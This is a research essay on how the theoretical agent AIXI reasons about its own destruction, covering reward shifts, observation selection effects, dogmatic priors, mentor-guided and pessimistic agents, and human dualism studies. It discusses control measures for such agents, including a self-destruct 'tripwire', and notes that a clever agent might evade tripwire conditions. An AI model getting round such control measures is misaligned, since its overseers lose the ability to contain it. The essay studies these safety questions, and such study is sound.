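$$0.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots)=\frac{0.5}{1-0.9}=5$$

and an action that brings certain death is worth 0, so the agent chooses safety. Now subtract 1 from every reward. The safe action pays −0.5 at every step and is worth −5. Death is still worth 0, because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from. The agent now chooses death.

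Martin and colleagues proved two results about AIμ, an agent that already knows the true environment. If all rewards are zero or positive and some action offers more than zero, AIμ never takes an action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

Where the future never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every plan's value by the same 10 points and leaves their order unchanged. An engineer might therefore change the reward scale from 0–1 to −1–0 for convenience and expect the same behavior. But the change would also affect how the agent treats smaller risks. If each step carries a 10% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives, the stream of 0.5s is worth about 2.4 instead of 5. On the lowered scale it is worth about −2.4 instead of −5, so the agent would prefer the dangerous route to the safe one.

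Death has a value of 0 in AIXI because a dead agent receives nothing, not because anyone judged death to be worth 0. A designer who dislikes this result can add an explicit death state to the agent's model and give it a reward, which will then shift up or down with the other rewards.

Martin and colleagues wondered whether designers might exploit the effect. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, and it might do so instead of improving itself toward superintelligence. Existing proposals for such a "tripwire" required someone to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a clever agent might find a way around it. This proposal needs no such condition. But Martin and colleagues called the idea tentative and admitted that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, since someone has to give it a way to destroy itself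 without harming anyone else.

The tripwire works only if the agent can tell which actions would kill it. AIμ can by definition, but AIXI has to infer this from a prior and a history that never includes its own death.

### Evidence from surviving

Solomonoff's normalization turns a world with a 10% risk of death at every step into a risk-free twin that is otherwise as similar as possible. It does this by dividing each percept's probability by the total for all percepts. If the risky world has a 60% chance of a dark image, a 30% chance of a bright one and a 10% chance of no percept, the twin has a two-thirds chance of dark and a one-third chance of bright. Whichever image arrives, its probability in the risky world was 90% of its probability in the twin.

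Let the two worlds start at equal odds. Each step that the agent survives multiplies the odds on the risky world by 0.9, so after 20 steps they are

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

to 1. The agent's belief that it lives in the risky world has fallen from 50% to about 11%. Its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step has fallen from 5% to about 1%. If it does live in the risky world, the chance is still 10%.

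Martin and colleagues proved that the odds can never shift toward the risky world. Only the agent's death could favor that world over its twin, and a dead agent doesn't update its beliefs. They attribute the result to an "observation selection effect", a term they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because the agent sees only the histories in which it is alive. The agent is worse off here than in Bensinger's extra-bits argument, where the odds on a fatal anvil stayed fixed because no anvil had landed yet. This agent has run the risk 20 times and counted each escape as evidence that there was no risk.

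The agent's reasoning is sound. If 500 agents start in the risky world and 500 in the safe one, about 61 of the first group and all 500 of the second are still alive after 20 steps. About 11% of the survivors therefore live in the risky world, which is the probability each survivor assigns to being there. The 61 are badly wrong about their own situation, but nothing they have seen distinguishes them from the other survivors. An agent's own survival can only lower its estimate of the danger, so any correct fear of death has to come from its prior or from other kinds of evidence.

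A further theorem shows that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimated risk of death along the path it actually takes goes to zero in the limit, even if the path is dangerous. The proof uses Solomonoff's convergence bound to show that AIXI's predictions approach those of the risk-free twin, which has no missing probability. With a constant 10% risk of death at each step, only about one agent in 38,000 survives 100 steps, so almost none live long enough for the limit to matter. The theorem matters more in practice where the danger is rare or fades with time, because many agents then survive long enough for their estimated risk to approach zero.

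The restriction "along the path it actually takes" is important. In the cliff example, AIXI's belief in the danger never fades, because it stays on safe ground, where it faces no risk and learns nothing about jumping. A robot that crosses an icy road every morning will stop worrying about the ice after enough crossings, but one that walks along a cliff every morning can remain as wary of the drop as it was on its first day. Martin and colleagues distinguish between an agent learning that it will live forever and concluding that it is immortal. AIXI learns that it will live forever if it keeps doing what it does, but it may still believe that it would die if it did something else.

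A robot that has never dropped an anvil on itself is in the same position as the robot on the cliff, so the vanishing estimate of risk doesn't show that AIXI grows careless about anvils. The cliff example doesn't show that AIXI is careful either, because the probability it gives to a deadly drop stays wherever the prior set it. Suppose safe ground is worth 5, as before, and AIXI's only other hypothesis about the drop is that the agent lands unharmed in a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 10. AIXI jumps if it gives the deadly hypothesis a probability below one half. Years of walking along the edge won't change that probability, so whether it jumps depends only on the prior.

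### Missing probability as ignorance

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter offered a rival reading of the gap. A program that stops printing might represent a world that has ended, but it might also be a forecaster that has no further predictions. If a weather service gives a 50% chance of rain and a 25% chance of dry weather, and leaves the remaining 25% unassigned, people conclude that the chance of rain is between 50% and 75%, not that there is a 25% chance of there being no weather.

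On this reading, a semimeasure represents a set of ordinary probability distributions (a credal set) containing every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. The missing probability may be divided in any way among continuations of the history, and the agent has no opinion about how.

To value an action under a family of probability distributions, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954 and which extends the idea of an average to cases where the probabilities don't add up. For these semimeasures, it equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the family, and the agent picks the action for which this value is highest. The lowest value comes from giving all the missing probability to the worst thing that could happen next. Suppose a bet pays 10 on a 0 and 4 on a 1, with probabilities of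 1/2 and 1/4 and the remaining 1/4 missing. The Choquet integral treats the missing quarter as more 1s, so the bet is worth 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. If the missing quarter is instead treated as death, which pays nothing, the bet is worth 6.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that this gives the same values as the recursive definition if the lowest possible reward is 0. The worst continuation is then an endless run of 0s, which is equivalent to death on the other reading. An AIXI with rewards from 0 to 1 would therefore behave the same way whether its missing probability meant death or ignorance, and it would avoid an action that left all the probability missing. Wyeth and Hutter describe the match as almost a coincidence.

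Negative rewards no longer make death attractive. When rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is an endless run of −1s, so an agent that assumes the worst has no incentive to seek out the gap. The values below use the same discount of 0.9.

| Action | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Every reward lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, 0.5 per step on the original scale | 5 | −5 |
| All probability missing, read as death | 0 | 0 |
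| All probability missing, read as ignorance | 0 | −10 |

On the ignorance reading, both actions lose the same 10 points, so the agent still chooses safety. Shifting the scale for convenience therefore leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, as the engineer expected.

The readings can also lead to different choices when every reward is positive. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. The agent weights successive steps by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, compared with 1 for always taking action 1. But the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so an agent that reads the missing probability as ignorance expects at least 1 at every step, plus an occasional extra point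 from action 2. Those extra points add 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or 1/3 in all, which makes action 2 worth 4/3, and the agent takes it every time.

The arithmetic of survival is the same on either reading, because the agent updates its beliefs by the same rule, but its meaning changes. Suppose one weather forecaster leaves 10% of its probability unassigned every day, and another assigns all of it in the same proportions. The first loses credibility relative to the second each day, whatever the weather, and after 20 days the odds of the first against the second are 0.12 to 1. This involves no paradox or selection effect, because nobody was in danger.

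Wyeth's post about this work, *AIXI with general utility functions*, repeats his doubts about the death reading. One difficulty is that programs can stop for reasons unrelated to danger. "Print the camera images and stop after step 1,024" is a fairly short program, because 1,024 is a power of 2 and takes few bits to describe. This program contributes to AIXI's loss at that step whether the robot is under an anvil or in a locked cupboard.

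Another difficulty comes from the variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions, whose predictor can fail in an environment that only copies those actions back. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter showed that normalization fixes this, because the normalized predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Normalization only divides the missing probability among the percepts in proportion to what they already had, so it wouldn't have helped if the original predictor had favored the wrong percepts. The original predictor must have repeatedly left a substantial amount of probability missing, in a world that copies a bit and never ends. If the missing probability is an estimate of death, that estimate is repeatedly too high. Both the failure and the fix make sense if it is instead a gap in the forecast. AIXI itself does better here, since Martin and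 colleagues proved that its estimated risk of death goes to zero in any safe computable environment.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the ignorance reading has a weakness too, since not knowing what comes next is not in itself a reason to expect the worst. They suggest that a well-justified form of normalization might be better than the Choquet integral. The death reading also gives designers more freedom, because they can assign any value to a history that ends, including a high one for a machine that finishes its job and stops. Valuing the gap by its worst continuation rules that out, because an ending can then never be worth more than the worst way of going on. On the evidence so far, the mathematics is consistent with the death reading but doesn't favor it.

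### Where the anvil fits in

Even if semimeasure loss is read as a probability of death, it is a poor measure of what AIXI expects from an anvil. AIXI's best chance of foreseeing the damage is a program that reads the camera's wire and prints 0s once the wire goes dead. Such a program predicts a percept at every step, so it contributes nothing to the semimeasure loss, although it describes the robot's destruction most accurately. AIXI could be nearly certain that an anvil would flatten its camera and computer while its official probability of death stayed close to zero.

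AIXI can represent any schedule of risks, but this doesn't help it choose the right one. It can consider the hypothesis that its percepts will stop when something crushes a certain computer in the basement, but also the same hypothesis about the robot's left wheel or the teapot on the shelf. Until one of these things is crushed, all three hypotheses fit its history equally well. A naturalized reasoner has a reason to single out the computer, because it believes that the computer produces its percepts and thoughts. AIXI can favor the computer only if that hypothesis has the shortest program, and no theorem about semimeasure loss implies that it does.

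*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps the interpretation of missing probability as death, but distinguishes two places where probability can be missing. The environment may fail to produce a percept, which means that the world has ended, and the agent with it. Or the agent's policy may fail to produce an action, which means that the agent has ceased to exist. A broken computer fits the second case more naturally. But Hutter's AIXI always has an action for any history it receives, so all of its missing probability is on the environment's side. It can predict that its percepts will stop, but not that it will stop choosing actions while the world continues.

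Martin and colleagues' definition of death doesn't cover damage that falls short of destruction. Suppose the anvil misses the camera and the motors but cracks a memory chip. Percepts keep arriving and the robot keeps moving, so by their definition it hasn't died, and the correct semimeasure loss is zero. Yet whatever now controls the robot may have lost half its history and may no longer be maximizing anything. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues that none of AIXI's hypotheses make its future behavior depend on a material object that holds its memories. He adds that pointing a camera at the chip wouldn't give it such a hypothesis. AIXI could learn to predict every image of the crack and remain just as confident that its memory was intact.

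## Can training or hand-written warnings make up for the blind spot?

Training might teach an agent to protect its own computer even if the agent has no reason to single that computer out. Bensinger concluded that a programmer would have to foresee each danger, because a Cartesian agent learns which percepts tend to follow which others. If it has always seen a cliff edge before a drop in reward, it will avoid cliff edges, but it doesn't recognize that cliffs, volcanoes and anvils can all break the machine it runs on.

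A naturalized reasoner needs fewer warnings because it can learn from what happens to others. *The Problem with AIXI* uses the example of a hallucinogen that Bensinger has never taken. He can't predict its effects on him in any detail, but he can study what it does to mice, to other people or to a computer that simulates a brain. He can then use his beliefs about how his brain produces his experiences to guess what those brains experience, and what he would experience if he took the drug. Similarly, a naturalized robot that saw a solvent ruin another robot's circuit board would have reason to keep the solvent off its own, even if no programmer had thought about solvents.

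Xia, the defender of AIXI in the dialogue, thinks the right rewards could produce the same behavior without any of this understanding.

### Penalties and a supervised childhood

Xia would lower AIXI's reward slightly whenever it starts to lift an anvil above its head, and raise the reward whenever it moves away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI doesn't need to know that volcanoes are deadly as long as it expects no reward there. Bensinger answers that this suits some jobs better than others. A robot looking for a cure for cancer doesn't need to go near cliffs, so its trainers can punish it for approaching one. A robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the cliff's edge, where a single wrong movement can destroy it without warning.

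Xia then suggests giving AIXI a long early training period in a controlled laboratory. The trainers would make small, barely safe changes to its hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that the right arm slows down, until AIXI had an accurate model of its own machine. Bensinger has three objections to relying on rewards to teach AIXI this.

One problem with training is that AIXI would learn what its trainers think is deadly. The penalty comes from a person who presses a button, so AIXI will try to predict when that person will press it. Suppose it works out that a certain gas corrodes its chips and that none of the trainers knows this. It will then expect no penalty for going near the gas, and it will be more confident of this the better it understands the trainers.

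Small punishments also don't teach the agent to expect a permanent loss. In the earlier example, an agent has 100 steps left, receives a reward of 0.5 at each, and thinks dropping the anvil might raise every later reward to 1. If it expects no harm, it drops the anvil when it gives that outcome a probability above about 1%. A single penalty of 1 raises the threshold to only about 3%. If the agent instead expected zeros forever when the attempt failed, the threshold would be just over 50%. To deter the agent at any probability, the penalty would have to be at least 49, the most it could gain by dropping the anvil.

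Xia would use a series of increasing punishments to teach AIXI to expect a huge one. Bensinger replies that avoiding the huge punishment might then dominate everything AIXI does. The designers would also be assuming that people can trick an extraordinarily good predictor into expecting a punishment that will never come.

His remaining objection is that AIXI will notice the trainers' hands moving toward the button before each punishment and suspect that without the hands there would be no punishment. As a good Bayesian, it would test this when the trainers were away, and find that it could go near the edge of the cliff without being punished.

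One reader of the dialogue doubted that AIXI would learn so narrowly. A program that says damage to the body lowers the reward is shorter than one that lists fire, lava, acid and sharks and makes an exception for anvils, so the Solomonoff prior should favor the general rule. And if heat sensors lowered the reward gradually as AIXI approached a fire, the simplest extrapolation would be that going closer lowers it further.

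This is a fair answer to the objection about small punishments, but it doesn't solve the problem of trainers pressing the button themselves. If a person presses the button, the most accurate explanation of the penalties includes that person, and AIXI is good at finding accurate explanations. Designers could avoid this by wiring the heat sensor straight to the reward, much as pain works in people, so that the penalty arrives whether or not anyone is watching. But such a sensor can warn only of dangers that hurt a little before they kill, which excludes a falling anvil because it doesn't touch the robot until it lands.

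### Deleted hypotheses and a false memory

Since rewards have these limits, Xia suggests changing AIXI's beliefs instead. The designers could delete every hypothesis that predicts rewards above the minimum will continue after percepts that a programmer recognizes as a reliable sign of imminent death. They would then scale up the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses to make up for the deleted ones.

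Bensinger replies that nobody could write the list of hypotheses to delete. A programmer could easily delete those that predict rewards after a certain time step, but a disaster can come at any step. To delete the right ones, the programmer would have to work out in advance every sequence of images a camera might record just before the disaster. Even a 100-by-100-pixel camera, with each pixel black or white, can record 2^10,000 different single images. A short rule could cover many of them at once, but it would have to identify fatal situations from raw percepts, which is the knowledge the agent lacked.

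Xia also hopes that AIXI could rely on someone else's judgment. Its hypothesis space contains every computable way of predicting percepts, including Bensinger's, so training might lead AIXI to consult a simulated naturalist about anvils. But AIXI's only evidence for a program is its record of predicting percepts. Bensinger replies that, by the extra-bits argument, simpler programs with the same record would outrank the naturalist. AIXI would need good judgment of its own to know which program to consult, and when.

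One patch would start AIXI in a hell, a simulation full of awful experiences, and only then connect it to its body. AIXI might conclude that it would return there if anything destroyed the body, and so behave like an agent that fears annihilation. Bensinger expects this false belief to lead to others, since the simplest program that generates both ordinary physics and a hell may differ from ordinary physics in other unexpected ways. Xia says that AIXI will test any such side effects and find them false. Bensinger answers that if AIXI is too frightened of hell to test the belief, it may also avoid harmless things, and if it is willing to test its beliefs, it may eventually conclude that people once put it in a nasty simulation and that this has nothing to do with anvils.

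### A prior that threatens hell

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that changing AIXI's prior, instead of its memories, can give it a fear that it never tests. The feared outcome is "hell", a reward of 0 forever on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the recursive definition of value, hell is worth exactly as much to AIXI as death.

They start with any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ, which is AIXI's usual weighted average of possible environments. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π and sends it to hell the first time it does anything else. The new mixture is

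$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. As long as the agent follows π, the two parts make the same predictions, so no percept can shift their relative weight. The probability of hell for disobedience stays at 1/(1+ε), and any other action is worth at most ε/(1+ε). With ε = 0.1, AIXI is 91% sure that leaving π means hell, and it expects at most 0.09 from leaving. It will stay with π as long as π promises more than 0.1. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because it can make AIXI conform to any policy at all.

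If π never goes near an anvil, neither does this AIXI, except perhaps when it expects so little reward under π that it has little to lose. But Bensinger was right that such a fear would spread, because it covers every departure from π, harmless or not. In one example, AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI follows π and gets only a third of the bits right, although guessing at random would get half.

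Leike and Hutter meant the result as a criticism of AIXI, whose behavior depends heavily on the choice of universal machine. The result isn't much use as a safety measure, since the designers have to supply π, and a policy that was both safe and useful would already be most of what they wanted from AIXI. They could threaten hell only for certain events, but then they would have to define those events, which would again require a list like Xia's.

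### Why thorough exploration is fatal

The anonymous specialist saw AIXI as no worse off than any other learner, and thought that trainers could teach it the way adults teach children, with punishments and some deception. AIXI might even be easier to teach than a teenager, because it explores no more than is strictly rational. The specialist added that AIXI is not guaranteed to become nearly optimal in every environment, and thought this would help anyone who had to teach it.

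*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem that supports the specialist. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected reward eventually approaches the best it could still get from where it is. An agent stuck at the bottom of a pit with no way out therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

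The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning a course of action that brings nearly maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens to an asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or permanently loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, and note that, as mental hospitals know, even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves. They proved a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time.

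The proof works because no experience can refute the hypothesis that trying something one more time will bring maximal rewards forever. However many times the agent has failed, there is a computable environment that fits that history and in which the next attempt succeeds. An agent that gave up would do badly in that environment, so an agent guaranteed to do well in every computable environment has to try everything infinitely often, including things that might destroy it. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, only about one agent in 23,000 survives a thousand attempts.

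AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring, though Yudkowsky thought it would drop the anvil to test a hypothesis much like this one. In a simplified example from Cohen and colleagues, the agent can take a sure reward of 0.5 at every step or try a second action, which pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially gives a 50% chance that the second action will never pay. Trying it once at the start has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always taking the sure reward. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102 in 103. Another try then has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent sticks with the sure reward.

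Yudkowsky's prediction therefore fits agents designed to explore everything better than it fits AIXI. The prediction also has little to do with dualism, because the theorem concerns only what an agent does and would apply equally to a naturalized reasoner with the same guarantee. One of the three theorists recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

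### Mentors and pessimists

An agent that can't safely try everything can learn by watching a mentor. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions, and otherwise takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward. It has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor.

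They tested an approximation of Mentee on a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help on about 7% of its steps. The test favored Mentee, since few real mentors know where every trap is. The theory also covers only the safety of Mentee's exploration, and doesn't rule out that Mentee will destroy itself while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

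To prevent that kind of mistake, an agent needs some caution about its own beliefs. The specialist had suggested that a pessimistic AIXI might be "really easy to control while still very capable", though it would need a bit of pushing. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out an agent of this type. At each step, it ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst case:

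$$\pi_t^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}}V_\nu^{\pi}(h)$$

Here *M* is the set of models the agent kept, and *V* is the reward it expects from policy π in model ν after history *h*. The agent hands control to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a worst case of 0.

This agent too does at least as well as its mentor in the limit, and asks for help less and less. The safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event *E* on its own initiative. The probability that it respects the precedent for its whole life is at least

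$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where *w*(μ) is the prior probability of the true model μ. The proof uses a second model, which matches the true one until *E* happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever, and *c* is the ratio of its prior probability to that of the true model. Until *E* happens, the two models agree about everything, so the fatal one never loses ground. In the extra-bits argument, this was bad for AIXI, because it could never confirm that an anvil would end its percepts. It protects a pessimist, which can't refute the fatal model either and has to plan for it as long as the model stays in the set.

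This answers Bensinger's objections to penalties better than a bigger penalty would. The mentor doesn't have to recognize dangers, only to avoid causing them. The loss the agent guards against is permanent, and nobody has to stand by to press a button. The designers don't need a list of fatal events, because the theorem covers every event that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

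However, the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the fatal clause takes 20 bits, so that the model containing it has about a millionth of the true model's weight, and a long apprenticeship has raised the true model's probability to one half. To guarantee a risk below 1%, the formula requires 1 − β to be less than about 5 billionths. An agent that takes such improbable models seriously will also heed many absurd warnings, and the mentor will have to be the first to do many harmless things. The theorem also assumes that the agent considers the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as tractable only when its models are very simple.

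Their results about performance hold only in the limit. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead considers runs of a given length *T*. Its measure is the probability of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. This is the product of the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks add up quickly. An agent with a 0.1% chance of disaster at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The goal is therefore for the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's to shrink to zero as *T* grows. An algorithm can achieve this by adjusting its settings to *T*.

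*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain from acting when a situation looks unfamiliar. Plaut proved that an algorithm that starts by exploring no matter what it sees can have infinite expected loss. If every situation is far from anything familiar, there is no safe way to explore. Plaut's cautious algorithm does learn when situations arrive at random from a fixed source, but its guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it would mean little for a camera image. Abstaining also helps only where doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for a robot under a falling anvil.

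Wyeth and Hutter's agent, which treats missing probability as ignorance, is also pessimistic, but only about the probability its hypotheses leave unassigned. This pessimism does not protect the agent against a program that confidently predicts an ordinary view of the workshop after the anvil lands, because such a program leaves no probability unassigned.

### What only a Cartesian agent needs

Any learner that can die needs a way to learn what would kill it without trying it. A naturalized reasoner that has never seen anything crushed won't know what an anvil does to a circuit board, and it could easily die finding out. It needs built-in knowledge, a mentor, a record of other machines' accidents or a protected training period. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents let children explore where they might break an arm but not where they might break their necks, and suggest that artificial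 agents may need a theory of parenting too.

A Cartesian agent may also need help applying what it learns to itself. An AIXI robot that watched the solvent ruin an identical machine would learn as much about solvents and circuit boards as the naturalized robot did. But it may still need a warning that its own rewards are at risk, unless its prior happens to favor a program that reads its percepts from the right wire.

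A pessimistic AIXI would avoid the solvent even without a warning. If it were pessimistic enough, it would also avoid a harmless soap that it had never used, even after watching the other machine wash with it safely every day. Those washes don't rule out the hypothesis that the soap is fatal only to the AIXI's own robot, so the mentor would have to wash the robot first. A naturalized reasoner could learn from the other machine that the soap was safe.

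## If people are often dualists, why do they not drop anvils on their heads?

A naturalized robot can learn from another machine's accident because it takes itself to be the same kind of thing. Bensinger thinks people do this too, and that this is partly why they avoid fatal mistakes. Wyeth reports that Hutter, by contrast, always insisted in their conversations that AIXI wouldn't drop an anvil on its head, because people historically believed in a metaphysical soul and mostly got along fine anyway.

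If Bensinger has his facts right, a naturalized view of oneself can lead to caution, though other things might too. If Hutter has his facts right, they refute the claim that every dualist eventually destroys itself, but not the narrower claim that AIXI would, because AIXI might lack whatever kept the human dualists alive.

Human dualists also hold different beliefs from AIXI. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger mentions people who think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but that complete brain damage frees it to go somewhere better. Such people have a good reason to avoid a concussion, a reason AIXI would lack if it couldn't imagine damage to its own thinking. They also know that death happens. Bensinger argues that if people can talk themselves into a happy ending even though "we have death in our hypothesis space", an agent without death in its hypothesis space should do so even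 more easily.

A commenter under Wyeth's post suggested that early Christianity had to make suicide a sin because its other doctrines made it tempting. A convert could be baptized, which would remove all sins, and then die before committing new ones. Wyeth replied that AIXI doesn't believe in heaven and treats an end to its percepts as a reward of 0 forever. But AIXI does consider programs in which the anvil brings high rewards, which for AIXI would amount to heaven.

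### People who feel no pain

The same commenter pointed out that people feel pain when they damage their bodies, whatever they believe about their souls. Another commenter argued that anyone who cites people as proof that an agent can avoid the anvil without a built-in penalty like pain must first show that people avoid it without pain, and said that they don't. People who can't feel pain may poke themselves in the eye to see how others react and go blind, or jump off a roof to impress their friends. Some walk on a damaged foot until it turns septic.

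Doctors call this condition congenital insensitivity to pain, and their case reports support much of what the commenter said. Akhaddar and Malih (2014), in *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain*, describe a 13-year-old boy whose mother brought him in with neglected wounds on his toes. He had injured himself since his first years and had lost a toe and part of a finger, although his mental development was normal. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a boy in a Turkish family who burned his face, neck and body with hot liquid at 15 months, apparently without pain. His comprehension was normal at 18 months, but he bit himself, knocked his head and fractured his skull several times.

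Pain alerts people to injuries and makes them stop what they are doing. Children with congenital insensitivity to pain have neither safeguard. A three-year-old in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain without Anhidrosis* hurt his little toe while playing and never complained, so it became infected and he lost it. Mughal and Farhat (2021), in *Case Study of a Rare Genetic Disorder*, describe two siblings who kept scratching their eczema because it didn't hurt, which made it hard to cure. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, a report on another pair of siblings, attributes many of the wounds seen in this disorder to curiosity. That is very close to Yudkowsky's picture of an agent that drops an anvil on its head to see what happens. Yet nothing in these reports suggests that the children have unusual beliefs about minds and bodies. They differ from other children in that pain doesn't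 deter them from hurting themselves.

Case reports can't show how common any of this is, because doctors tend to write about patients who arrive badly hurt. Some forms of the condition also impair learning, which could cause accidents by itself. Other forms prevent sweating and lead to dangerous fevers, so a patient's early death may not be due to recklessness. The two boys with normal development are therefore the most useful cases here, but two cases are too few to estimate how much of human caution is built in.

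Pain can't fully explain why people avoid injury. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat et al., 2024) reports that people with the condition can live longer with careful medical attention, so knowledge, even a doctor's, can partly substitute for pain. People who do feel pain also avoid many things that have never hurt them. Some of this avoidance may be inherited. Evolutionary psychologists explain the fear of heights as a product of natural selection, and such a fear works without any theory of what a fall does to the mind. But nobody inherits a fear of high-voltage cables. As Bensinger says, people have to learn about those from others, and dualists can learn this too.

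Wyeth answered that neither he nor Hutter meant to argue that people manage without pain. He thought it wise to build something like pain into AIXI's rewards. If engineers left it out, they would have to keep AIXI from damaging itself until it knew enough to protect its hardware. He expected a sufficiently smart agent with a single goal to avoid harming itself after that, even without pain sensors. Another objection was that the engineers would have to explain to AIXI what its body is. Wyeth replied that they could have the robot's sensors send "pain" signals without defining its body. The objector accepted this and added that AIXI could receive such signals long before it understood them.

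This is a reasonable design, but it weakens the argument from history. If pain kept human dualists alive, their survival shows that pain works, but is weak evidence of how a dualist would fare without it. Wyeth's expectation about a smart agent without pain sensors has to be based on AIXI's mathematics, because human history contains no such agent.

### What happened to Baby Mouse

Hutter's argument also assumes that people were dualists. The psychologist Jesse Bering thinks they still are, including many who would deny it. In a study published in 2004, he and David Bjorklund showed 200 children aged 3 to 12 a puppet show in which an alligator ate a character called Baby Mouse. The experimenters told the children that Baby Mouse was "not alive anymore", then asked about his body, such as whether he would ever need to eat again, and about his mind, such as whether he still wanted to go home.

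Bering describes the results in *Never Say Die* (Scientific American). Of the youngest children, 85% said that the mouse's brain no longer worked, yet most of them also said he had feelings, such as hunger, thirst or lingering anger at his brother. Older children gave fewer answers of this kind. If children simply picked up the idea of an afterlife from adults, Bering would expect the opposite, since older children have had longer to pick it up. He adds in *The Cognitive Psychology of Belief in the Supernatural* (American Scientist, 2006) that the youngest children hardly ever mentioned heaven, God or spirits, and that most children, even the oldest, refused to say that the mouse had stopped loving his mother.

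In a summary quoted in *Cognitive Pyschology and Faith in Life After Death* (2007), the blogger Dave Munger reports that adults' and kindergartners' answers to questions about knowledge and belief were statistically indistinguishable. He adds that only 40% of the college students in the study said the dead mouse no longer believed he was smarter than his brother.

A preschooler who says that the mouse's brain has stopped but the mouse is still thirsty makes roughly the mistake that Bensinger expects from AIXI. The child understands the physical damage but doesn't conclude that it affects the mind. The comparison is limited because the child is talking about a mouse, while AIXI would be predicting its own next percept. A question like "Is he still thirsty?" may also lead a small child to treat the mouse as a character who is still around.

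Bering had earlier asked undergraduates about Richard, a man who died instantly when his car hit a utility pole. The questions included whether Richard was still thinking about his wife and whether he could still taste his breath mint. Some of the students had already ticked a box saying that a person's conscious personality ceases permanently at death. Yet 32% of this group's answers implied that emotions and desires survive, and 36% implied that knowledge does. One student in the group, who found the questions silly, said Richard must know he is dead because he can now see that nothing comes after death.

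Bering explains such answers by proposing that people imagine death by drawing on their own experience, which never includes being unconscious. He also points out that nobody can learn from their own experience that they have died. AIXI has the same difficulty with a program that ends its percepts, since it can never observe the ending. If Bering is right, people start with a blind spot much like AIXI's, and even those who reject the soul would sometimes reason like dualists. Since they avoid anvils too, Hutter's case would be stronger than he made it.

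### Are people natural dualists?

A much larger study, *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, had more mixed results. Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues told 10,195 adults in 24 countries about Bill, whose grandmother had just died in the hospital, and asked what she could still do.

| Bill's grandmother... | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| can still be hungry | 5% |
| still has a functioning brain | 11% |
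| can still hear Bill's voice | 33% |
| still knows Bill's favorite food | 42% |
| still wants to talk to Bill | 42% |
| still loves Bill | 59% |

Since 59% thought that the grandmother still loved Bill and only 11% thought that her brain still worked, at least 48% must have believed that she loved him without a working brain. That sounds like dualism, although people also say "she still loves you" to comfort a grandchild. Hearing is closer to the anvil problem, because it would mean perceiving something after the sensor is destroyed. By the same subtraction, at least 22% expected her to hear without a working brain.

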